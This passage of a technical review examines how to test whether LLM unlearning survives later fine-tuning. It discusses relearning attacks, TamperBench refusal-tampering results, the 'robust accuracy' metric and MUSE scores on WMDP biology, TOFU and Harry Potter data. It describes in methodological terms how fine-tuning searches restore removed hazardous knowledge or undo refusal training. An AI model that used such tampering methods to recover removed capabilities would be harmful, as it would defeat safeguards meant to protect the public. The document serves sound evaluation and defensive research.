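Published tests can be very short. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the *BLUR* experiment on facts about famous people, each run had 4 steps of 16 examples, or 64 examples in total. That was enough to compare training texts, which was their purpose, but passing a test of this size shows only that a method resists four steps at one learning rate. In the first-name experiment, a pair that had occurred five times returned in 2% of cases after 7 steps and in 97% after 17.

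Short runs are still a good way to begin, because a failure is informative at any run length. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that a single training step on 64 examples raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of eight unlearning methods. There would be little reason to spend more compute testing those six.

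The number of test questions also limits what the test can rule out. If none of ten forgotten names comes back, the result doesn't rule out a true recovery rate of 26%, because ten misses in a row would happen about one time in twenty at that rate. The corresponding rate is 45% with five questions and 18% with fifteen.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the strength of the test. The study tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, not whether unlearning lasts, but both questions raise the same problems of test design. Its main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model gives more useful answers to harmful requests.

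Booster, a protective method, looked successful in a weakened fine-tuning test but not in the full-strength one. In the weakened test, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. In the full-strength test, every version of Booster and of a second protective method scored at least 0.82.

Using a large number of fine-tuning steps doesn't guarantee a thorough test either. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred. The independent testers probably searched harder for settings that break the protection.

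### Settings that need to vary

If the learning rate is too low, the weights barely change and any unlearning method will pass. If it is too high, training damages the model, which then fails the forget-set questions even if unlearning did not remove the knowledge. The evaluator should try several rates, check that the model has learned the new task and measure its general ability after each run.

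Hossain and colleagues build such a check into their search by excluding runs that make a model lose more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they dropped this limit, the search could select badly damaged models. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, although its answers still scored as harmful. In an unlearning test, such damage is more likely to hide the recovery of unlearned knowledge than to exaggerate it.

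**Number of steps.** Recovery can peak in the middle of a run, as it did in both TOFU experiments, so the evaluator should score the model at several points. This adds little computing time. In *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), making a one-billion-parameter model unlearn TOFU authors with NPO took about 20 minutes, while computing one metric took about three seconds. If training texts differ in length, the evaluator should compare them after the same number of steps.

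**Full or low-rank training.** Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to save memory, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B and A are narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. People with modest hardware will often choose LoRA, so a realistic test should include it.

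Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning. But their learning rate was fifty times higher for LoRA (10⁻⁴ versus 2 × 10⁻⁶), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low-rank training. Using the same rate for both would also be unfair, because LoRA generally needs a higher one. A better test searches for the most effective rate for each method. LoRA can also be used for the unlearning itself, and Hu and colleagues found that this made the unlearning easier to undo.

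**Repeated runs.** Fine-tuning runs differ by chance in the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, in the starting values of the new matrices. If one run in five restores the forgotten material, a test with a single run will miss this 80% of the time, and a test with five runs will miss it 33% of the time.

Judging a method rather than one particular model also requires testing several unlearned models. Yang and colleagues found that small changes in the unlearning settings can change the results greatly, and that good settings for one model or dataset often don't suit another. The training loss was a poor guide to these results, because it changed steadily during unlearning while the balance between forgetting and retention improved at first and then got worse.

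### What broad test suites found

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each at different stages. With one published model added, they had 65 models. They ran 11 kinds of test on them, five that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or activations, including fine-tuning. To choose the best version of each method before these tests, they computed

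$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

where W is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, U is a weighted average of three general tests, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after unlearning. A score of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance on WMDP and lost nothing else. ELM lost 0.46 on WMDP and 0.033 in general ability. Its score is (0.46 − 0.033)/0.45, or 0.95.

The table shows the tests' effects on five of the selected models. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and RR (representation rerouting) turns the activations for forget-set text away from their original direction. MT-Bench measures the quality of written answers.

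| Method | WMDP after unlearning | After the best prompt test | After the best test that alters the model | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM had nearly the best score before the tests, but the tests raised its accuracy to the original model's level. Prompts alone barely raised RR's accuracy, but it reached 0.66 when the tests could alter the model. TAR resisted the tests best, but it could barely write a usable answer.

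Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. But their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples, so those limits do not apply to every result.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of how much accuracy prompts could restore. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning runs, one full and one low-rank, restored at least as much accuracy as the best of the five prompt tests. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt test, which the people developing the other tests had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore worth including even if outsiders will only be able to query the model.

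Tests that need little compute are a less certain guide to fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to adversarial prompts correlated more with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that unrelated fine-tuning behaved like some of the prompt tests, while training on related text or the forget set behaved differently. The two groups used different prompts and methods, and until someone resolves the disagreement, neither kind of fine-tuning can substitute for the other.

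The suites also show why an evaluator should report both the worst case and the average. Of the nine fine-tuning runs that Che and colleagues tried on TAR, only one had a marked effect. They describe a rise of more than ten points in the text, but according to their results table it can be only about eight. The average would have hidden that run, and the worst case alone wouldn't show that the other eight achieved little. Someone trying to recover the knowledge needs only one run that works, and the average suggests how long they might have to search. For accidental recovery, the share of ordinary runs that bring the material back is more relevant.

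*TamperBench* reports both figures for 21 models. For each combination of model and test, Hossain and colleagues searched over the training settings for 40 trials and kept the most harmful result within the limit on lost ability. All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. CRL, a protective method for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after deliberate attacks at 0.85, a difference that a single average over all the tests would have made harder to see.

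If a search tries 40 fine-tuning settings, luck alone will put the highest score above the average, so the comparison models need the same number of trials. It also helps to choose the settings on one half of the test questions and report the result on the other half.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Data | Training budget | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
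| Does ordinary adaptation bring the material back? | Several unrelated tasks | Long enough to learn each task, with scores at several points and repeated runs | The unlearning survived these tasks at these settings but may not survive relearning | Ordinary users may restore the material by accident, and the knowledge was probably still in the weights |
| Can someone recover the rest from partial or public information? | Related text without the answers, varied in topic and in form | Equal steps for every text, several learning rates, full and low-rank training | These texts did not restore the tested facts, though others might | The model still had the knowledge, provided the retrained model does not gain it from the same text |
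| Does the model relearn faster than one that never saw the data? | The forget set | Identical runs for the unlearned and retrained models, with frequent scoring | The test found no head start | Traces of the forget set remain if the unlearned model is clearly faster |
| How much could a determined person recover? | All three kinds | A search over settings for each kind of data, with a limit on lost general ability | The unlearning withstood a search of this size | At least one practical way to restore the material exists, however good the average looks |

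## Robust accuracy: scoring a model through unrelated fine-tuning

An evaluator who fine-tunes an unlearned model on several unrelated tasks, and scores it repeatedly along the way, soon has dozens of error rates. Wang and colleagues condense each run into one number, which they call robust accuracy:

$$RA = \frac{FQ_{1/4} + FQ_{1/2} + FQ_{1}}{3}$$

FQ is forget quality (error rate), the share of forget-set questions that the model gets wrong. The subscripts mark the points a quarter of the way through the run, halfway through and at the end. In a run of eight epochs (passes through the training data), the evaluator scores the model after epochs 2, 4 and 8. Error rates of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.42 at those points give a robust accuracy of 0.50. The average doesn't include the score before fine-tuning, so a paper has to report it separately.

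### Why the name misleads

In research on adversarial attacks, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them to cause mistakes. An image classifier that recognises 60 out of 100 altered photographs has a robust accuracy of 60%, and the ideal is 100%.

In unlearning, "robust accuracy" means the share of wrong answers. A robust accuracy of 0.42 on WMDP means that the model answered 58% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three points. As with forget quality before fine-tuning, the target on WMDP is about 0.75 rather than 1. The results tables list robust accuracy (RA), a fraction of wrong answers, next to fine-tuning accuracy (FA), a percentage of right ones, which adds to the confusion.

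The name also suggests a harsher test than Wang and colleagues run. An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change, whereas they average results from fine-tuning that isn't meant to recover the unlearned material. Fan and colleagues compare relearning with adversarial robustness, and unrelated fine-tuning with out-of-distribution robustness, which means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. By that comparison, "average error rate during unrelated fine-tuning" would be a clumsier but more accurate name.

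### The six-task protocol

Wang and colleagues used RMU or NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP material, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the unlearned model on each of six datasets: GSM8K, AGNews, SST-2, MNLI, WinoGrande and QQP. In WinoGrande, the model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and in QQP it must judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. At each scoring point, they tested the model on the WMDP biology questions.

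Each run continued until convergence, which the paper defines as a change of less than 1% in fine-tuning accuracy over three consecutive epochs. Its appendix says two, so anyone repeating the test has to choose between the two definitions. The batch size was 10 for GSM8K and 64 for the other datasets, and the learning rate came from a search between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Differences within that range can change how much a model recovers, so an evaluator should publish the rate chosen for each run.

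Training to convergence makes sense because a company adapting a model would also train it until it had learned the task. It can also require much more training than a fixed budget allows. Fan and colleagues used 8,000 examples for each task, which is a little over one pass through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, while the convergence rule requires at least a few passes. This could be one reason RMU survived unrelated fine-tuning in their experiments but not in the earlier study, although the two groups also used different models.

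The convergence rule makes models harder to compare because it can score them after different amounts of training. If one model converges after four epochs and another after twelve, the quarter mark falls at epoch 1 for the first and epoch 3 for the second. It is fairer to choose one run length per task, long enough for every model to learn the task, and score all the models after the same epochs.

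### Results on Zephyr-7B

The table gives averages over the six tasks. Invariance regularization, the method Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty during unlearning to make the model less sensitive to later fine-tuning. The versions shown here used only GSM8K for this penalty.

| Model | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 | 82.5 |
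| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 82.4 |
| RMU with invariance regularization | 0.68 | 0.65 | 82.3 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.3 |
| NPO with invariance regularization | 0.56 | 0.56 | 81.2 |

The original model's scores are an essential control. Its error rate hardly changed, so fine-tuning on the six tasks neither taught it the answers to the biology questions nor made it forget them. If its error rate had risen to 0.50, for example, part of every unlearned model's robust accuracy would have come from damage caused by fine-tuning.

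The original model already gets 37% of the questions wrong, so RMU's robust accuracy of 0.42 is only a small gain. On the scale used earlier for forget quality, where the original model is 0% and chance is 100%, RMU scores (0.42 − 0.37)/(0.75 − 0.37), or about 13%. With invariance regularization, it scores (0.65 − 0.37)/0.38, or about 74%. Both models scored about 82% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect but only a little of the regularized version's. After fine-tuning, NPO scored about 26% and regularized NPO 50%.

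The paper's introduction reports a 23% average improvement in robustness for RMU. This is the difference between 0.65 and 0.42, or 23 percentage points on the error-rate scale. The relative gain is 55% (0.23/0.42), and the improvement on the rescaled measure is about 61 points. The 23% figure therefore understates the result, if anything, and a reader who took it as a relative gain would expect a robust accuracy of only about 0.52.

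The choice of task made little difference for RMU, whose robust accuracy was 0.41 or 0.42 on all six. The recovery also doesn't seem to depend on practice at WMDP's answer format. Most of the six tasks ask the model to pick from a few options, as WMDP does, but GSM8K requires a written solution, and training on GSM8K restored as much accuracy as training on the others. The format matters because Yoon and colleagues found that training text can restore forgotten answers by sharing their form. The choice of task mattered more for NPO in the experiments by Fan and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B.

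RMU's three error rates average 0.42. If none of them was below the original model's 0.36, the first, at the quarter mark, was at most 3 × 0.42 − 2 × 0.36, or 0.54. RMU started at 0.68, so in that case it had lost at least two fifths of its effect by then.

GSM8K was both one of the six test tasks and the task used for regularization, which could have given the regularized models an advantage. It didn't in this case, since regularized RMU also averages 0.65 on the other five tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried regularizing with GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande. With RMU, this version scored 0.63 on those three tasks and 0.65 on the other three. An evaluator should still report scores on the regularization tasks separately from the rest, because other methods may depend more on the tasks they trained with.

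These figures are for one model, and the same method can score very differently on another. When Wang and colleagues used plain NPO to unlearn WMDP material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the robust accuracy was 0.61, against 0.29 for the original model. That is about 70% of the way from the original's score to chance, compared with 26% for the same method on Zephyr-7B. A new method's robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without results for established methods on the same model.

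### Fine-tuning accuracy as a control

High robust accuracy shows nothing about the unlearning if the model failed to learn the new task, which can happen when the learning rate is too low or unlearning has left the model hard to train. Wang and colleagues therefore also report fine-tuning accuracy. Regularized RMU reached 82.3%, almost the same as the original model, so its resistance did not come from a failure to learn. NPO ended about two points lower, with the largest gap on MNLI (81.2% against 85.3%). They say that regularization improves fine-tuning accuracy, which is true for NPO, but it lowered RMU's average by 0.1 points.

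Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Change Is Damage* how resistance to relearning and poor learning can go together. They used GradDiff to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the two authors in the 1% TOFU forget set, then added training to protect the unlearning. Both versions of this protective training simulate relearning and teach the model to keep withholding the forgotten answers. One version penalises any change that the simulated relearning makes to the model's predictions on the retain set. The other compares the model with a reference model that has been through the same simulated relearning, so it penalises only the changes added by the protective training.

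All three models started with about 61% accuracy on AGNews and were then fine-tuned on it for one epoch of 891 steps. The forget score is the share of the reference answer's wording that appears in the model's answer.

| Model | AGNews accuracy after the run | Forget score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 82.0% | 19.3 → 22.2 |
| With protection that penalises any change | 78.9% | 18.6 → 18.9 |
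| With protection that penalises only added change | 85.2% | 18.5 → 19.3 |

The version that penalises any change regained the least of the three, but it also learned the least, so it may partly be resisting training in general. The version that penalises only added change is more convincing, because it learned the most and regained less than one point. However, the differences in recovery are small, and only plain GradDiff ended above 19.7, the average score for answers paired with the wrong questions.

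The gap in learning was larger when Li, Tao and colleagues increased the weight of the retain-set penalty. They fine-tuned both protected versions on 1,000 general instructions and took each version's highest forget score across several learning rates and run lengths. These scores were close, at 12.6 for the version that penalises any change and 13.7 for the other. But in separate AGNews runs, the version that penalises any change reached 74.4% and the other reached 84.6%, compared with 86.7% for the original model.

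Repeated unlearning may also make models harder to change. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested image classifiers on a series of unlearning requests and found that the weights changed less with each new one. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning language models, but it is a reason to check fine-tuning accuracy carefully on a model that has handled many unlearning requests.

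A high fine-tuning accuracy can also be uninformative if the model could already do the task. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Qwen2.5-14B models on GSM8K, the RMU model could already solve most problems, while the NPO model had to relearn how to write a solution. Some of RMU's greater resistance in that run may therefore come from how little the model had to change rather than from how well the method protects its unlearning. An evaluator should report accuracy on the new task before and after the run, and include at least one task that all the models initially do badly.

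It also helps to check that the control figures are consistent. In their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues list the original model's GSM8K accuracy as 0.75 in a column of percentages, and they use 0.75% to calculate its published average of 75.0%. The correct figure is almost certainly 75%, which would raise the average to 87.4%. The published figures suggest that the unlearned models, which averaged 85% to 86%, learned the new tasks better than the original did. With the correction, they learned slightly less well overall and much less well on GSM8K, where they reached only 55% to 57%.

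Fine-tuning accuracy can't show why the model still fails the forget-set questions. Wang and colleagues print text their models wrote when given the openings of biology passages. After fine-tuning, the plain RMU and NPO models continued fluently, while the regularized models still produced strings of symbols or repeated words. One of the passages only described mRNA vaccines as an achievement in the history of vaccination. The regularized models could learn the new tasks, and their MMLU scores before fine-tuning were close to those of the plain models, but they had evidently lost the ability to write about some harmless biology. Such over-forgetting counts as success when models are scored by robust accuracy.

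### What the average hides

Suppose two unlearned models start with an error rate of 0.68, and the original model's is 0.37. During fine-tuning, one scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.37, and the other scores 0.49 each time. Both have a robust accuracy of 0.49. But the first ends with all the knowledge back and may only have taken longer to recover it, while the second lost part of its unlearning early and then held steady. A company that adapts the first model will use the version from the end of the run, so the 0.60 at the quarter mark doesn't help it.

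The table adds a third invented model, which recovers everything halfway through and then gets worse at the questions again.

| Scores during fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Final value | Minimum | Fall from 0.68 to the final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.50, 0.37, 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

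The final value is the best single number for ordinary adaptation, provided the run is as long as a real user's would be. Wang and colleagues use it to compare versions of their method across fine-tuning tasks. But it would overrate the third model, whose error rate rose again in the second half of the run. Anyone who stopped training halfway would have had a model with the knowledge fully available.

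The minimum catches this case. It is also harder to inflate by accident. Damage to the model raises the error rate, which can improve the average and the final value but can't produce a low minimum. The minimum's weakness is that it is biased by chance. With about 1,300 biology questions, chance alone can move a single score by up to about 0.03 in either direction, so the lowest of 20 scores will tend to be slightly too low. Computing the minimum for the original model in the same way and comparing the two addresses this. To account for someone deliberately looking for the best settings, the minimum should also cover different learning rates and run lengths, as in the instruction-tuning test by Li, Tao and colleagues.

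The change from the starting score separates weak unlearning from unlearning that fine-tuning has reversed. Fan and colleagues rank methods by this change. On Zephyr-7B, this puts NPO ahead of RMU, even though RMU scores higher before fine-tuning. RMU starts at 0.68 and loses 0.26, while NPO starts at 0.52 and loses only 0.05. But a method that did nothing would also lose nothing, since the original model scores 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.37 after. NPO had less to lose because it had moved the model only 41% of the way to chance. A small change is therefore a good result only if the starting score was close to the target.

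The full curve contains all of these numbers and takes little more work to produce. The evaluator should score the model most often at the beginning, when recovery can be fastest. In the AGNews runs described above, Li, Tao and colleagues scored each model at 24 points, several early on and the rest 50 steps apart. The evaluator can also plot the error rate against fine-tuning accuracy instead of the number of steps, as Wang and colleagues do for GSM8K and AGNews, to compare models that have learned the same amount. If one model reaches 79% on AGNews after 200 steps and another after 800, the fair comparison is between their forget-set scores at those two points.

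## Running MUSE before and after fine-tuning

MUSE scores recitation (VerbMem), answers about the forget set (KnowMem) and retained knowledge separately. Running it before and after fine-tuning therefore shows which of these comes back. Wang and colleagues did this in the appendix of their paper on invariance regularization. They used NPO, with and without the regularization, to unlearn the BBC articles (News) or the Harry Potter novels (Books), then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the six unrelated tasks from their WMDP experiments.

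### The starting scores

The table gives the scores before fine-tuning. The retrained model's scores come from Lee and colleagues because Wang and colleagues did not include that model.

| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: retain | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
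| NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| Regularized NPO | 0.0 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.2 |

Neither unlearned model matches the retrained one. On News, both reproduce less of the text than the retrained model does, but they still answer more questions correctly. On Books, both score 0 on KnowMem, which tests knowledge of the novels, while the retrained model scores 28.9 even though it was not trained on them. A rise in KnowMem from 0 to about 29 on Books would therefore bring an unlearned model closer to the retrained one.

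### The recovered share

To compare scores that start at different levels, an evaluator can compute the recovered share, which is how much of the drop caused by unlearning the later training has reversed:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{original} - \text{before}}$$

Fine-tuning on WinoGrande raised NPO's VerbMem score on News from 2.53 to 57.27. The original model scores 58.40, so fine-tuning recovered 54.74 of the 55.87 points lost in unlearning, or 98%. The next table gives NPO's News scores after each task, with the recovered share in brackets. Wang and colleagues report the scores but not the shares.

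| Fine-tuning task | VerbMem | KnowMem | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.4 (59%) | 52.7 (52%) | 47.3 (58%) |
| AGNews | 14.0 (20%) | 53.9 (57%) | 44.4 (43%) |
| SST-2 | 3.6 (2%) | 44.1 (15%) | 38.8 (14%) |
| WinoGrande | 57.3 (98%) | 65.0 (105%) | 54.4 (96%) |
| MNLI | 32.5 (54%) | 48.6 (34%) | 46.5 (54%) |
| QQP | 33.5 (55%) | 54.2 (58%) | 45.9 (51%) |

NPO's unlearning appears to survive fine-tuning on SST-2 almost intact but to disappear after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. Passing on one unrelated task is therefore weak evidence that unlearning survives fine-tuning in general. The failure on WinoGrande is much more informative, because its short puzzles about people and objects can't teach a model the wording of BBC articles.

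It isn't clear why the tasks differ so much. The SST-2 model learned to classify reviews with 97% accuracy, but it may have needed only small weight changes to do so. We can't check this because the table gives neither the length of each run nor the accuracy before fine-tuning. Similarity of subject doesn't explain the difference, since AGNews consists of news articles yet brought back much less of the BBC wording than WinoGrande did.

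The recovered share becomes unstable when a method has hardly lowered the score. In the original MUSE results, for example, Task Vector left VerbMem on News at 57.2, so a rise of one point would count as a recovery of 83%. The share also doesn't make methods with different starting scores fully comparable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) raises this problem for the plain difference between the scores before and after. Its solution is to save the model after every epoch of unlearning, run the same relearning test on each saved version, and compare methods at versions that had forgotten about the same amount. For the News results, that would mean comparing the regularized model with an NPO model whose KnowMem also started near 47.

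### VerbMem and KnowMem together

Judged by VerbMem alone, the regularized model looks almost perfect. It stays at 0.0 on Books after all six tasks, and on News it never rises above 2.1. KnowMem gives a different picture:

| Fine-tuning task | News: NPO | News: regularized | Books: NPO | Books: regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 52.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
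| AGNews | 53.9 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| SST-2 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 23.6 |
| WinoGrande | 65.0 | 48.7 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| MNLI | 48.6 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 28.5 |
| QQP | 54.2 | 46.2 | 31.6 | 24.8 |

On Books, the regularized model's KnowMem rose from 0 to 31.5 after fine-tuning on GSM8K, above the retrained model's 28.9. The 2.6-point gap is too small to mean much by itself, but the model can clearly answer questions about the novels again, though it still doesn't recite them. Its KnowMem stayed below 28.9 after the other five tasks, while plain NPO's ended above that level every time.

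On News, the regularized model's KnowMem hardly changed. Its average over the six tasks is 47.0, the same as before fine-tuning, so its average recovered share is close to zero. But the model had not forgotten enough to begin with. Its score was already about 14 points above the retrained model's 33.1, so unlearning had covered only 55% of the distance from the original model to the retrained one. Plain NPO had covered 75% of that distance before fine-tuning and lost much of it afterwards. After fine-tuning on SST-2 or MNLI, the two models scored within a point of each other.

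### Zeros that suggest broken text

A VerbMem score of zero is also suspicious, because even the retrained model scores 20.8 on News. The regularized model can answer short questions about the articles, but when given the opening of one, it apparently writes text that shares almost no words with the article.

The garbled biology passages from Wang and colleagues' WMDP runs suggest what this looks like. Their paper highlights them in green as successful unlearning, although they show over-forgetting that survived fine-tuning. An evaluator who finds a VerbMem score near zero should read a sample of the continuations before counting it as a success.

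The regularized model's advantage on WinoGrande may be partly due to its learning the task less well. The News version reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for plain NPO. Guessing gives 50%, so its improvement over guessing was only about half as large. Weaker learning can't be the whole explanation, because on each of the other five tasks the two models' accuracies differ by little more than two points and the regularized model's VerbMem still stays near zero.

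### Recovery or repair

Fine-tuning also restored knowledge that the models were supposed to keep. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, plain NPO's retain score on News rose from 36.3 to 54.4, almost the original model's level. On Books, the regularized model's retain score rose by 11 to 18 points, depending on the task. None of the six tasks teaches facts from the retain sets, so the models must still have had this knowledge. Unlearning had only made it harder to use.

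This makes a rise in KnowMem on the forget set harder to interpret. If fine-tuning repairs a model's general ability to answer questions, the model will also do better on forget-set questions whose answers it can guess or infer from the retain set. On Books, repair alone could plausibly raise KnowMem from 0 to about 29. Plain NPO ended between 31.6 and 38.0, so only the last 3 to 9 points are evidence that information from the novels survived unlearning.

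VerbMem on News is less ambiguous. Repairing a model that writes garbled text might bring its score back to about 20.8, the retrained model's score. Repair can't explain the 57.3 after WinoGrande, because a model that doesn't know the articles can't guess so much of their wording. But VerbMem was only 14.0 after AGNews, so the recovered share of 20% could be entirely due to the model writing normal sentences again.

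### The missing control

To separate repair from recovery, the evaluator has to fine-tune the retrained model on the same task. The original model needs the same treatment, since fine-tuning may change its scores too. The unlearned model can then be placed between the two:

$$\text{excess share} = \frac{U - R}{O - R}$$

Here U, R and O are the scores of the unlearned, retrained and original models, all after the same fine-tuning. A result of 0% means the unlearned model scores the same as the retrained model, which was never trained on the forget set, and 100% means it scores the same as the original.

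Wang and colleagues report neither control. If the scores of the retrained and original models before fine-tuning serve as rough substitutes, some conclusions change a good deal:

| Result after fine-tuning | Recovered share | Excess share (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, News VerbMem, WinoGrande | 98% | 97% |
| NPO, News VerbMem, GSM8K | 59% | 39% |
| NPO, News VerbMem, AGNews | 20% | below 0% |
| NPO, Books KnowMem, GSM8K | 64% | 30% |
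| Regularized NPO, Books KnowMem, GSM8K | 53% | 8% |

The substitutes are unreliable because fine-tuning can change how any model writes. For example, GSM8K trains a model to write out whole solutions, and KnowMem gives long answers a low score when the reference answer is short. If the retrained Books model scored 20 after GSM8K, the regularized model's 31.5 would be 11.5 points too high, which would suggest that it retains a fair amount of knowledge about the novels. If the retrained model instead scored 32, the regularized model would show no more knowledge of the novels than a model never trained on them, and its rise from 0 would be repair.

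Li, Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with unchanged reference models in their work on protective training. They trained an unlearned model for ten ordinary learning steps without protection and compared its predictions on the retain set with those of two references. The distance from the reference without this training kept growing, although the model was only learning normally. The distance from the reference with the same training stayed at zero because the two models were identical. Their reference was another copy of the unlearned model, so comparing against it can show the effect of the protection but not whether the forget set has left traces.

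The controls are practical on MUSE because a retrained model already exists. Fine-tuning two unlearned models on six tasks takes 12 runs per corpus, and adding the original and retrained models brings this to 24.

### MUSE after relearning

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) also ran MUSE after relearning. They fine-tuned unlearned models on random samples from the forget set and averaged the results over five trials. On News, plain NPO's VerbMem rose from 0.0 to 56.6 and its KnowMem from 43.9 to 57.6. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande brought the NPO model of Wang and colleagues to 57.3 and 65.0, so on News an unrelated task can restore at least as much as the forget-set articles.

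On Books, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks never raised plain NPO's VerbMem above 9.7, but relearning raised it to almost 70. The table combines these results with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained each model on the forget set for one epoch. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) trains the model so that it still forgets when its weights shift slightly. WGA and SatImp are forms of gradient ascent that weight tokens differently. LUNAR steers activations towards those the model produces when it doesn't know an answer. BS-T suppresses both the forgotten words and likely alternatives to them.

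| Source | Method | VerbMem before → after | KnowMem before → after | Retain score before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Jia and colleagues | NPO | 0.0 → 67.5 | 0.0 → 45.3 | 34.7 |
| Fan, Jia and colleagues | NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 38.3 | 35.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | NPO | 10.4 → 68.6 | 12.9 → 46.1 | 37.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | GradDiff | 0.0 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 43.0 | 28.6 |
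| Yang and colleagues | LUNAR | 5.2 → 41.7 | 15.7 → 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | SatImp | 0.0 → 32.1 | 0.0 → 31.5 | 45.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | WGA | 0.0 → 28.4 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 42.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | BS-T | 0.0 → 23.1 | 0.0 → 25.3 | 46.5 |

The two NPO results agree closely, but it is unclear how much training the first one took. The SAM paper's text mentions 75 to 125 samples, while a figure caption gives 200 to 400 for Books and 400 to 600 for News.

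Fan, Jia and colleagues conclude that wording is more vulnerable to relearning than facts, because VerbMem rises by more points than KnowMem. The recovered share supports this only on News, where plain NPO recovered 97% on VerbMem and 72% on KnowMem. On Books, it recovered 68% on VerbMem and 78% on KnowMem. VerbMem had more room to rise on Books because the original model scores almost 100 on it.

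They also tried a tenfold stronger version of SAM on Books. It lowered post-relearning VerbMem from 58.4 to 53.0, but KnowMem rose slightly and the retain score before relearning fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

Neither study fine-tuned a retrained model on the same data, so these scores mix old knowledge with new learning. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. After a full pass of fine-tuning on the novels, the BS-T model has a KnowMem of 25.3, while the retrained model scores 28.9 without training on them. A model that only lacked the knowledge should have been able to learn it from the text, so thorough removal probably doesn't explain the BS-T score by itself. BS-T may also have made the model worse at learning or at answering questions. Measuring the same model's accuracy on a new task would help test this.

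None of the three studies reports PrivLeak after fine-tuning. Anyone testing unlearning for privacy would have to add it and compute it against a retrained model that has had the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can also change the probabilities a model assigns to the forget and holdout texts.

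## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

If a model can answer questions about the forget set after further training on it, the training may have taught it the answers. On TOFU and MUSE, an evaluator can check this by giving a retrained model the same training. There is usually no retrained model for knowledge from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger instead train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first ones.

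### How a test can teach the answers

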